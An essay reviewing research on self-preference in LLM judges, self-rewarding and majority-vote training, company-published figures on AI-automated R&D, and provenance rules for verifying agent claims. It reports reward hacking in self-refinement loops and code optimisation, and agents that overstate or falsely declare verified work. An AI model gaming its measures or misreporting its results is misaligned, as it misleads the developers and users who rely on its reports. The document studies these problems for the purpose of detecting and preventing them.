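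Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to exam questions 62.0 percent of the time. It voted for other models' wrong answers about 43 percent of the time, so self-preference accounts for at most about 19 points. When GPT-4 compared summaries of news stories, it voted for its own inferior summaries 49.2 percent of the time. That rate is not evidence of self-preference, because GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries even more often.

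Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

The control also reverses the ranking by size. On one of the datasets that Chen, Wang and colleagues had used, Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own inferior answers 49.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance, and its self-preference after the control was −0.2 points. Qwen2.5-14B made far fewer such mistakes but showed 9.2 points of self-preference, and Qwen2.5-32B showed 11.9. A developer choosing a judge should still prefer the larger models because their verdicts are more accurate, but a larger share of their errors in their own favour seems to come from self-preference.

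A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because it would judge that answer correct whoever wrote it. When Roytburg and colleagues limited the substitutes to ones that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar, though less certain, so this doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining effect. The judges in this study are all older models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.

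Another way to separate self-preference from quality is to use a task that involves no writing. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and had each choose 20 that would work together. Because the models wrote no text, writing style could not reveal which one had made a selection. A simple program still identified the correct model 50.7 percent of the time.

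The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average, partly because some models made selections that every judge scored highly. Adjusting for this and for how strictly each judge scored left an average advantage of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when Chae and colleagues left out two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

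Excluding those judges is debatable, and the result of that analysis depends on it. Chae and colleagues therefore also ran an analysis with all ten judges that let the size of the bias vary by judge. They found no significant self-preference on average, but large differences between judges.

### A shared taste for model-written text

Models may simply like the way models write. In a 2025 study, Laurito and others had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one by a person and one by a model. All the models leaned towards the model-written product descriptions much more than people did. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to see whether each model had a particular liking for its own text. He described the rate at which model j chose text written by model i as

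rate = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ (only if i = j)

The term μ is the overall average, aᵢ is how attractive model i's text is to every model, and bⱼ is how strongly model j favours model-written text in general. The term γ is a model's preference for its own text beyond these effects.

For products, models chose their own descriptions 78.8 percent of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5 percent of the time, so γ was 1.3 percentage points. Żatuchin tested this difference by reassigning which model counted as "self" in all 120 possible ways, and 29 of these assignments gave a γ at least as large. Across products, papers and films, γ was 1.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

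The five models all preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, choosing them 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time.

Żatuchin estimates that the study had a 97 percent chance of detecting a self-preference of 5 points, so it is good evidence against a large effect in this setting. It can't rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points. Every choice was between a model's text and a human's, so no model chose directly between its own text and another model's. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question is relevant to its business.

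Other recent work still finds self-preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 image-reading models caption 4,500 photographs and score their own and one another's captions, producing 1.3 million scores. They rescaled the scores to remove differences in judges' strictness and in the overall quality of each model's captions. After this adjustment, all 12 models scored their own captions more favourably than the average judge did.

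Chance is unlikely to explain 12 out of 12, but favouritism isn't the only other explanation. A model that mistakenly detects a dog in an image may make the same mistake when it grades the caption. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a high score to its own caption even though it contained an invented detail. The rescaling doesn't distinguish this kind of repeated mistake from favouritism. Either one would let a false caption through to a user who relies on the score.

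### Favouring relatives

A developer can avoid self-preference by using a different model as the judge, but that judge may still favour models related to it. Koyama and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, an open model for images, favoured captions by other models in the LLaVA family. They suggest that shared components and overlapping training data cause this bias.

Żatuchin's review of the literature includes two studies in which no judge scored its own output. Awuni and others found that judges from four families of open models gave other models in their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Philipp and others, who used physicians' judgments of medical answers as a reference, found advantages of 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. Żatuchin's own reanalysis found no such advantage for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it included only one related pair, so it was unlikely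 to detect an advantage.

Models can also be related by inheritance, meaning that one has learned from the other's output. Li and others call the resulting bias "preference leakage". For instance, a developer might train a small model on answers written by a large one and then use the large model to grade it. The large model isn't grading its own text, but the small model has learned to write in a style that the large model scores highly, so the grade may rise even if the answers haven't improved. This is why Chen, Wang and colleagues took their gold judges from other families.

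Each of these corrections lowers the raw preference rates, which overstate self-preference. How much remains depends on the control, the task and above all the judge. In a comparison by Yang, Hu and others, 20 judges chose between answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. A particular judge can therefore be biased even when the average across judges is near zero, so a developer who wants to rely on a judge has to measure its bias on the task in question.

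### Does it matter what the judge is told?

If models favour their own work, stating who wrote something might be enough to change a judge's verdict. The evidence appears to conflict. Khullar and colleagues report that stating authorship has little effect, and that self-attribution bias arises when the conversation implies authorship. Chae and colleagues report that an authorship label alone biases judges in both directions.

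For their labelled experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections by the judge with selections by another model, choosing pairs that the judge had scored almost equally when the source was hidden. They then showed the judge each selection on its own, described once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the effect was the same whether the label was true or false.

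Six of the ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it had no label, and lower when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, but the drop was smaller for work labelled as its own.

The table compares the two designs.

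| | Khullar and colleagues | Chae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge rates | Insecure code patches | Sets of story ingredients; in a follow-up, research proposals |
| What varies | A statement that the judge wrote the patch, that another model did, or no statement | "Your own" or "another language model" |
| Where the work appears | In a user's message | In the evaluation request |
| Difference between labels | Typically within 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7; 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10 for proposals |
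| As a share of the scale | Up to about 5% | 7% for stories; 2% for proposals |

The last row shows that the two papers conflict mostly in how they describe their results. Khullar and colleagues call a difference of up to half a point small because they compare it with the much larger shifts they saw when a model rated a patch in its own part of the conversation. Chae and colleagues didn't test that condition, but they ran thousands of evaluations and could show that a difference of similar size was real.

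The subject matter probably explains some of the remaining gap. Whether a set of story ingredients is original is a matter of taste, and Chae and colleagues had matched the selections for quality, so the label was one of the few things that could change the score. A patch that runs untrusted commands has a definite flaw for the judge to find. The models also differ, since Chae and colleagues tested a newer generation. An experiment that varied both the labels and the positions, using the same models and items, would show how much each of these matters.

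In the follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12 points.

The two experiments may well have measured different effects. The label affected judgments whether or not it was true, while in the code experiments the bias was strongest when the model really had written the patch. Hiding the author's name from a judge would remove the first effect, but not the second if the patch still appears among the judge's own messages.

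### Changing the judge from the inside

Some researchers have tried to remove self-preference by changing the judge. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B compare its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They used three other models' judgments of which summary was better to classify each of Llama's votes for itself as justified or unjustified.

A reminder in the prompt about self-preference corrected none of the unjustified votes. The researchers then used steering vectors. A model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list added to them while the model runs. One way to build a steering vector is to take the difference between the average activations from fair verdicts and those from biased ones. Three of the four vectors they tested reversed 97 percent of the unjustified votes.

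However, the vectors built this way also reversed 87 to 93 percent of the votes in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. A judge that always voted against itself would reverse all of its votes for its own summaries, justified or not. Fine-tuning the judge on examples of good and bad verdicts corrected fewer of the unjustified votes, 49 percent, but reversed only 11 percent of the justified ones, so it distinguished the two better. The study covers one small judge and one rival, so these rates may not hold for others.

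Tsui instead used steering to reduce the blind spot. He computed the average difference in activations between an error in the model's reply and the same error in a user's message, then shifted the activations towards those for the user's message. This made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of the errors in their own replies. Steering too strongly undid some of the gain, and on simple questions the Llama model's accuracy fell from 48.6 to 27.3 percent at the strongest setting.

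Chen, Wang and colleagues found two other changes that reduced self-preference. When a third model rewrote both answers in the same lively style, Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, which suggests that much of its preference had been for style. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias in both. However, models trained on the same data are likely to share more mistakes, which would make a favourable grade from one weaker evidence that the other is right.

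## How developers use a model's verdicts on itself

A lenient grade does limited harm if a person only reads it. But developers use a model's grades of its own work to train it further, so a mistaken grade changes the model itself. They also cite a model's ratings of itself in public claims about what it can do.

### Approval as a reward

Many training methods need a score for every answer the model gives. People can supply the scores, but Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that human preferences may hold a model to human level. They had the model score itself instead:

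1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, now prompted to act as a judge, scores them.
3. The developers form pairs of a better-scored and a worse-scored answer.
4. They train the model to make the first answer in each pair more likely and the second less likely.
5. The new model starts again at step 1.

After three rounds of self-rewarding training, Llama 2 70B outranked Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. A different model does the grading, so the result didn't depend on Llama's judgment of its own answers, though preferences that models share may have contributed. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods performed poorly on mathematics. A likely reason is that a model can judge tone or clarity by reading, but can't judge a calculation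 unless it can do the calculation itself.

The model doesn't even have to write a verdict. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the logarithm of the probability π that the model already gives it:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Suppose a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. At one training strength, each round of training squares the odds between them, so the first answer's share rises from 60 to 69, 84 and then 96 percent. The calculation does not depend on which answer is right. This training helps when the model's most common answer is usually right, and otherwise makes a mistake more frequent.

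### Letting the samples vote

For questions with a short final answer, developers can use a vote. *TTVS* (2026) sets out the procedure, which it takes from a 2025 method called TTRL. The model answers a question N times, and a program extracts the final answers a₁ to aN. The most common one, y*, becomes the answer key, and each attempt i earns

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a model is calculating the 10 percent tax on a $100 order with a $20 discount, and training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. If six of ten attempts give $10 and four give the correct $8, the six wrong attempts earn the reward and training pushes the model away from $8.

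*TTVS* calls this reward signal robust, but *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two ways it can fail. The sample's majority answer may differ from the answer the model would give most often over unlimited attempts, or that most frequent answer may itself be wrong. More attempts fix only the first error. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the correct answer when a question has two candidate answers.

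| Chance that one attempt is right | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% | 2% |

On the second kind of question, extra computing power makes the voted labels more reliably wrong. More training examples don't help either. The paper's upper limit on the trained model's error has one part that shrinks as examples accumulate and another that measures the mismatch between the voted labels and the true ones, which may not shrink.

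Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, each attempt is right 70 percent of the time. On the other 40, each attempt is right 20 percent of the time, and most attempts share one wrong answer. The model's accuracy is 50 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60 percent, and an external test would record a real gain. But the model no longer produces right answers to the other 40 questions. Before training, ten attempts at one of those questions would have included a right answer 89 percent of the time, and someone with a reliable checker could have found it. After training, the reward is at its maximum on all 100 questions, so the developer can't use it to identify the 40.

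### What the verifier has to supply

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, divides such loops into a generator that produces answers, a verifier that scores them, and an updater that changes the model in response. He first shows that a verifier that gives every answer the same score produces no improvement on average. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so an equal push on each cancels out. Such a verifier is the training counterpart of an endorsement with a likelihood ratio of 1.

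For verifiers that do discriminate, he breaks each training step into parts:

actual step = ρ × ideal step + generation noise + verification noise + bias

The ideal step is the one that would raise the true score fastest, and ρ measures how well the verifier's scores line up with the true ones. If the bias is negligible, one can expect a step to improve the model when

ρ > (ηL / 2) × (ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V))

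Here η is the step size, and L limits how sharply the true score can curve as the model changes. SNR(G) and SNR(V) are the signal-to-noise ratios of the generator and the verifier. Chojecki calls this condition the Variance Inequality. He argues that when a model checks its own answers without outside help, the verifier is as noisy as the generator, and realistic training rarely meets the condition. He calls this the Hallucination Barrier, and advises developers whose training has stalled to strengthen the verifier with outside structure, such as compilers or proof checkers. In Go, the rules are a perfect verifier because they settle who won, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by playing against itself.

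"Barrier" is too strong a word for this inequality. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still improve. The step size η multiplies everything on the right, so a small enough step satisfies the inequality for any positive ρ, however noisy the verdicts are. Noise by itself therefore slows self-training but doesn't prevent it.

The more serious obstacle is bias, which the theorem sets aside. For a model that checks itself, Chojecki also takes ρ to be about 1, which assumes that its verdicts track the truth. A model with a settled misconception breaks both assumptions, and smaller steps only slow its movement in the wrong direction. Chojecki writes in his discussion that such a verifier "inherits the generator's blind spots", but his inequality doesn't measure this effect. His proposed council of models that judge one another's answers has the same problem.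 Averaging their votes reduces noise but leaves the bias from shared mistakes, which Kohli found to be common, as did Hossain and colleagues.

A self-graded loop needs a verifier that, on balance, scores better answers higher than worse ones. A developer can confirm that it does only by using an outside answer key.

### Higher scores for the same essay

A model's scores can drift away from quality even when nobody trains it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) reports an early experiment in which one model, given two different prompts, both wrote and evaluated essays. The evaluator gave a score and feedback, the writer used the feedback to revise the essay, and the cycle repeated. Human annotators scored the essays separately using the same criteria. The model's scores rose while the human scores stalled or fell.

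The model and the people used the same criteria, so different standards do not explain the divergence. The paper calls it reward hacking, the general term for raising a proxy measure without achieving what it stands for.

Reward hacking doesn't require a self-verdict. In an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, which *SpecBench* (2026) reprints, agents repeatedly revised programs to improve a quick measurement taken by running them. On a benchmark of code for graphics chips, 73.8 percent of the optimisations improved the measurement with no gain on the real task, as did 46.8 percent on a benchmark of algorithm problems. So replacing the model's opinion with a measurement removes the circularity, but the developer still has to choose a measurement that the agent can't improve without doing the real task.

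### Claude's rating of Claude's work

A figure that a developer publishes about its model can involve two kinds of self-judgment. The model judges itself if its own ratings are the evidence, and the company judges itself if it chooses the measure, collects the data and announces the result, even if every number comes from a billing system. Replacing the model's ratings with human ones would stop the model from judging itself, but the company would still be judging its own product. An outside organisation would solve that problem, but the model would still be judging itself if the organisation relied on its ratings.

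Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in September 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues for using internal data because public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up AI development.

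The ratings use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that it runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic drew on internal records, including Slack messages. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* adds that in July researchers sampled 20 percent of each week's activity, and that an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks.

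A rater that was equally generous in both months couldn't have produced the rise. If Anthropic used the same rater in both months, the February figure means that the rater mistook at most about 1 percent of other work for AL4 that month. But such mistakes may have become more frequent as the work changed. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was rated AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was rated AL3, just below the AL4 boundary. "Close direction" and "supervision" differ by degree. If the rater promoted one in ten AL3 tasks to AL4 and made no other errors, the true AL4 share would be about 19 percent instead of 26. People who know the work could estimate that error rate by rating a sample of tasks without seeing Claude's labels.

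The records are another possible source of error. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often overstate how much of a job they covered. If agents wrote some of the messages and documents that the rater read, their overstatements could pass into the index, and a different rater reading the same records could make the same mistake.

According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk. Anthropic also checked for a problem unrelated to the rater. The index would exaggerate automation if people had moved on to new kinds of work missing from the task list. TecnoAndroid reports that a comparison with the tasks of January 2026 found no increase in entirely new human work.

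The index still does not measure speed, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while the remaining tasks limited progress.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6, 2026 that, by its own measurements, the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

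That complaint is about a company judging itself, and much of the evidence involves no model verdict. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices, and agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Both figures are observations, but they measure how much people used the agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the same point about the second figure, which shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

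OpenAI used a model, which it calls an "agentic classifier", to decide whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and it reports that success rates generally rose from January to July. It counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, so the verdicts rest on something beyond the agent's report. But tasks with clear outcomes may be easier than the rest, in which case the measured success rate would be too high for tasks overall. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have clear outcomes and agents complete 48 of those, a success rate of 80 percent. If they complete only half of the other 40, the rate across all 100 is 68 percent.

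OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for human direction, so a "success" here is often the joint work of a person and an agent. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary and says that measures of how often agents succeed are complex to develop and validate.

### Reviewers from outside

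An outside review can find faults that have nothing to do with a model's verdicts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR considered the answers weak evidence because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before automating it fully. METR kept these objections in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes that Anthropic was expected to make.

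Because METR can evidently reject a developer's case, its approval would provide some information. METR says it takes no payment for risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and free use of them.

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main finding, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR says most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing AI research.

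The company's own figures had been lower. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document in which Anthropic published the model's test results about six weeks earlier, put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic attributed an upturn in capabilities to human research instead of AI. These judgments cover different periods, so they don't directly contradict METR's, but they show that a company judging itself need not err towards the impressive answer. A high estimate advertises the product, but in a risk assessment it can also trigger the company's own safety commitments. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

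Readers can't easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and did so heavily. In the summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR writes that it was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence allowed several plausible readings, and METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

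METR judged the evidence independently, but it relied on data from Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own analyses of the acceleration. An outside reviewer can reinterpret such records and question the people who made them, but may still miss a mistake in the underlying measurement.

Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several organisations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. The evaluators could then draw their own sample of tasks and rate it without Claude, which would test the index independently, unlike rereading its results. The public would benefit only if the evaluators could also publish the error rates they found.

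## Rules on what may count as evidence

An outside evaluator can't check every statement an agent makes, but developers can build rules into the harness that limit what may count as evidence. These rules rely on provenance, the record of who or what produced a statement, when, and from which inputs.

### Matching the words

Under the simplest rule, the agent has to quote evidence for each claim. A program accepts the claim only if it finds the quotation, word for word, in an observation that came before the claim.

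In the tax example, the agent might claim that all tests pass and quote "212 passed". If it never ran the tests, the program won't find those words in any test output and will reject the claim. The program will also reject a claim that quotes only the agent's notes, provided the harness has recorded that the agent wrote them.

*FinVerify* (2026) applies a similar rule to answers about company finances. A language model lists the numbers behind an answer and quotes a source for each. A program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the evidence or doesn't contain the number. If the answer then lacks evidence it needs, the system abstains. This prevents the model from supporting an answer with an invented quotation. However, the model also labels each number with a period and a unit, and the program can't guarantee that those labels are right, so a genuine figure for 2024 could be mislabeled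 and used to support a claim about 2025.

The rule has the same weakness in the tax example. "212 passed" may come from a test run before the agent's last edit, or from a line that continues "3 failed". The tests may cover only the checkout code. The program also has to exclude words the agent wrote and then had the computer print.

An agent can also quote a success and leave out a failure. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was repairing a scheduling service. The agent tried the time "24:00", got an "invalid date" error, and five turns later declared the fixes verified. The harness had the error only as text on a screen, with no record linking it to a later test of the same input. As one remedy, the paper describes a list of failed checks. The harness removes a check from the list only when that same check passes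 on the current files.

The final harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, added four checks on the evidence that a task was complete. The share of successful runs rose from 56.75 to 64 percent on the 100 tasks used to develop the checks, and by about 3 points on a separate benchmark. The agent solved more tasks, but these figures don't measure how far a user can trust its claims of success.

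### Different checks for different claims

Exact matching suits numbers and quotations better than interpretations. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) therefore attaches an evidence type and a location to each claim. If an agent claims that a user's savings goal is $20,000, a program reads the stored goal and compares it with the claim. If the claim interprets a passage, a separate model call judges it. That call is given only the claim and the passage, so the agent's explanation can't affect the judgment, though the judging model may still misread the passage.

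Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, sorts claims into four types, taken from classical Indian theories of knowledge.

| Type of claim | How to check it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Fetch the record and compare the value | Whether the record is accurate |
| Citation | Fetch the source and compare the quotation | Whether the source is right |
| Inference | Replay the reasoning from its premises | Whether the premises are true |
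| Analogy | Recompute the similarity to a known case | Whether that similarity matters |

The first two checks give the same result each time unless the source changes. The other two do so only if a fixed procedure, such as a theorem prover, carries them out. If a language model carries them out, an auditor can repeat them but may get a different verdict.

Kadaboina classes an agent's description of its own abilities as a citation with the agent as its source, and calls this "weak grounding". A third party's test of the same abilities is a measurement, which counts as strong grounding. This gives an auditor the information that was missing from the "risk_expert" tool in Romanchuk and Bondar's example, though the auditor still has to decide how much weight to give a weakly grounded claim.

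Provenance can also replace agreement as the test for accepting a claim. *EviSearch* (2026) extracts results from clinical trial reports. Two agents extract the values, and a third extracts them again before it can see the others' answers. Even if all three agree, they could share an error, so a verifier looks for the value on the cited page. If it can't reproduce the value, the system marks it as uncorroborated and sends it for review.

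Developers can protect such records from later changes, but an authentic record may still fail to settle a claim. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) keeps a log of an agent's actions and only adds lines to it. A match between a file and its log entry shows only that the file hasn't changed since the system logged it. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) tested what different kinds of record can establish about the results of agent evaluations. Transcripts and generic signed receipts settled none of 12 claims, because they omitted information needed to work out the answer.

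### How GSAR scores a report

A report may contain dozens of claims, but the developer needs a single decision about whether to release it. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a score for this. He designed it at Oracle for systems in which several agents investigate a computer failure and another agent combines their findings. A model judge splits the combined report into claims and puts each one in one of four classes:

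- Grounded (G): the evidence supports the claim.
- Ungrounded (U): the evidence doesn't support it.
- Contradicted (X): the evidence conflicts with it.
- Complementary (K): the claim offers a valid alternative view that doesn't conflict with the others. For example, a report may attribute a slowdown to an overloaded processor and add that a network fault is also plausible.

The judge also labels the type of evidence, and each type has a weight between 0 and 1. By default, a direct match with a tool's output has a weight of 1 and an inference has a weight of 0.6. If W stands for the total weight of the claims in a class, the score is

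S = [W(G) + W(K)] / [W(G) + W(U) + ρ × W(X) + W(K)]

where ρ sets the penalty for contradicted claims and is 0.5 by default. The system releases a report that scores at least 0.80. If the score is at least 0.65 but below 0.80, a model rewrites the summary without gathering new evidence. Below 0.65, the agents investigate again. By default they can do this twice, after which the system releases the report with a warning.

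Suppose a report on the tax bug makes four claims, and use illustrative weights of 1 for tool evidence and 0.5 for inference. Three claims are grounded in tool evidence: the fault was in the checkout module, the patch changes the faulty line, and all tests pass. The fourth, that no customer will be charged twice again, is an ungrounded inference. The score is

S = 3 / (3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.86

and the system releases the report. Now suppose someone discovers that two of the three grounded claims rest only on the agent's earlier statements. The judge reclassifies them as ungrounded inferences, which leaves one grounded claim and three ungrounded ones:

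S = 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.40

The system now orders a new investigation. The report's wording hasn't changed, so the result depends entirely on whether the judge assigns the right labels.

### Gaps in the formula

Kamelhar's definition of evidence makes the wrong labels more likely. It includes both tool outputs and "prior claims", without requiring those claims to rest on an observation. Building on an earlier claim is reasonable if that claim can be traced back to a test result, but the definition would also let two claims support each other, like the statements in Bae's puzzles. To prevent this, a program could follow each chain of references and reject any that doesn't end in an observation.

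The second gap is in the arithmetic. If a report has no ungrounded or contradicted claims, the formula's numerator and denominator are equal, so the weights have no effect and the score is 1. A report made entirely of grounded inferences therefore scores the same as one made entirely of direct tool results.

This conflicts with one of the properties that the paper claims for the score. Property 6 states that replacing a grounded tool claim with a grounded inference "strictly decreases" the score. The proof in the appendix calculates the change as

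change in S = Δ × (D − N) / [D × (D + Δ)]

where N and D are the top and bottom of the formula and Δ is the change in weight, which is negative. The difference D − N equals W(U) + ρ × W(X). If both of those classes are empty, the change is zero. The appendix acknowledges this condition, but the main text leaves it out and concludes that a system can't swap tool evidence for inference without lowering its score.

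In the tax example, a report with three grounded inferences and one ungrounded inference scores 0.75, but the agent can raise the score to 1 by leaving out the ungrounded one. The two gaps can also combine. On the second day, the agent could report that the fix is ready, citing its own note that all tests pass. If the judge accepts the note as a prior claim, every statement is grounded and the report scores 1.

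Kamelhar suggests that developers with strict requirements push the weight of inferences towards zero. This doesn't solve the problem, because a report made only of grounded inferences still scores 1 at any positive weight. It also reduces the penalty for unsupported inferences. At a weight of 0.05, a report with three grounded tool claims and ten ungrounded inferences scores 3 / 3.5, or 0.86, the same as the original report with one ungrounded inference.

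The default penalty for contradictions is strange too, because refuting an ungrounded claim raises the score. With ρ at 0.5, a contradicted claim counts half as much against the score as an ungrounded claim of the same type. If new evidence refuted the ungrounded inference in the original example, the score would rise from 0.86 to 0.92. A developer could avoid this by setting ρ above 1, although the paper limits it to 1, or by refusing to release any report with a contradicted claim.

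### What the tests of GSAR measured

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public set of short claims that people have checked against Wikipedia and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Setting ρ to zero raised the average score for all four models used as judges, by 0.045 to 0.058 on 1,000 single claims. The formula guarantees that lowering ρ never lowers the score, so the increase shows only that the judges found some contradictions.

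The complementary class had the largest effect. When Claude Opus 4.7 judged 200 claims, 100 passed, but only 18 passed when Kamelhar counted complementary claims as ungrounded. He takes this as evidence that the class is useful. However, Opus had put 44 percent of the claims labelled as lacking enough information into that class, where they raised the score, so many of the extra passes may be mistakes. FEVER has no label for complementary claims, so its labels can't settle the question. The effect also shrank from 41 percentage points to about 2 when Opus judged 1,000 claims.

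The judges put only 31 to 37 percent of refuted claims in the contradicted class. In a smaller comparison with GPT-5.4 as the judge, GSAR caught 24 percent of refuted claims, while an existing measure, RAGAS faithfulness, caught 63 percent. But the comparison gave GSAR no credit for putting a refuted claim in the ungrounded class, even though that also lowers the score.

Opus 4.7, rather than a person, graded 50 single claims and 50 summaries that another model had written with deliberate errors. GSAR's scores, based on GPT-5.4's labels, had a correlation with Opus's grades of 0.53 for the single claims and −0.24 for the flawed summaries (95 percent confidence interval −0.49 to 0.02). The test therefore gives no evidence that a higher score meant a more faithful summary when the summaries contained errors, which is when a developer most needs the score. One reason was that GPT-5.4 often labelled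 statements such as "the passages do not mention X" as grounded, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained invented claims.

During the larger study, four runs that should have used different judges silently switched to the same simple program after a problem accessing the models. Kamelhar noticed that their classifications were identical and discarded the runs. If they had been kept, the results would have looked like agreement between independent models. The origin of verdicts therefore needs checking, as well as the origin of claims.

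### Fixing the rules before the evidence arrives

GSAR judges a report after an agent has written it. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, instead decide in advance what would justify each conclusion. In their main example, an agent reviews reports of software vulnerabilities. A company accepts a report for investigation if it has a description and meets either of two conditions:

1. It has a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed.
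2. It has a link to a published security advisory.

PRIME calls each sufficient combination an evidence route. A program separate from the agent stores the routes before any checks begin, so nobody can change the requirements to fit the results. As the agent runs checks, the program records each result in a ledger and rejects any conclusion without a complete route. For example, if the curator hasn't reviewed the advisory, the agent can't accept the report through the first route, and the program tells the agent to look for the link. If the agent stops early, the program can run the remaining checks itself.

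Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records about software flaws, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength. Stronger correct conclusions earned more points, up to 100, and unsupported ones earned none. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Condition | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
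|---|---|---|
| Agent without the full requirements | 13.0% | 17.9 |
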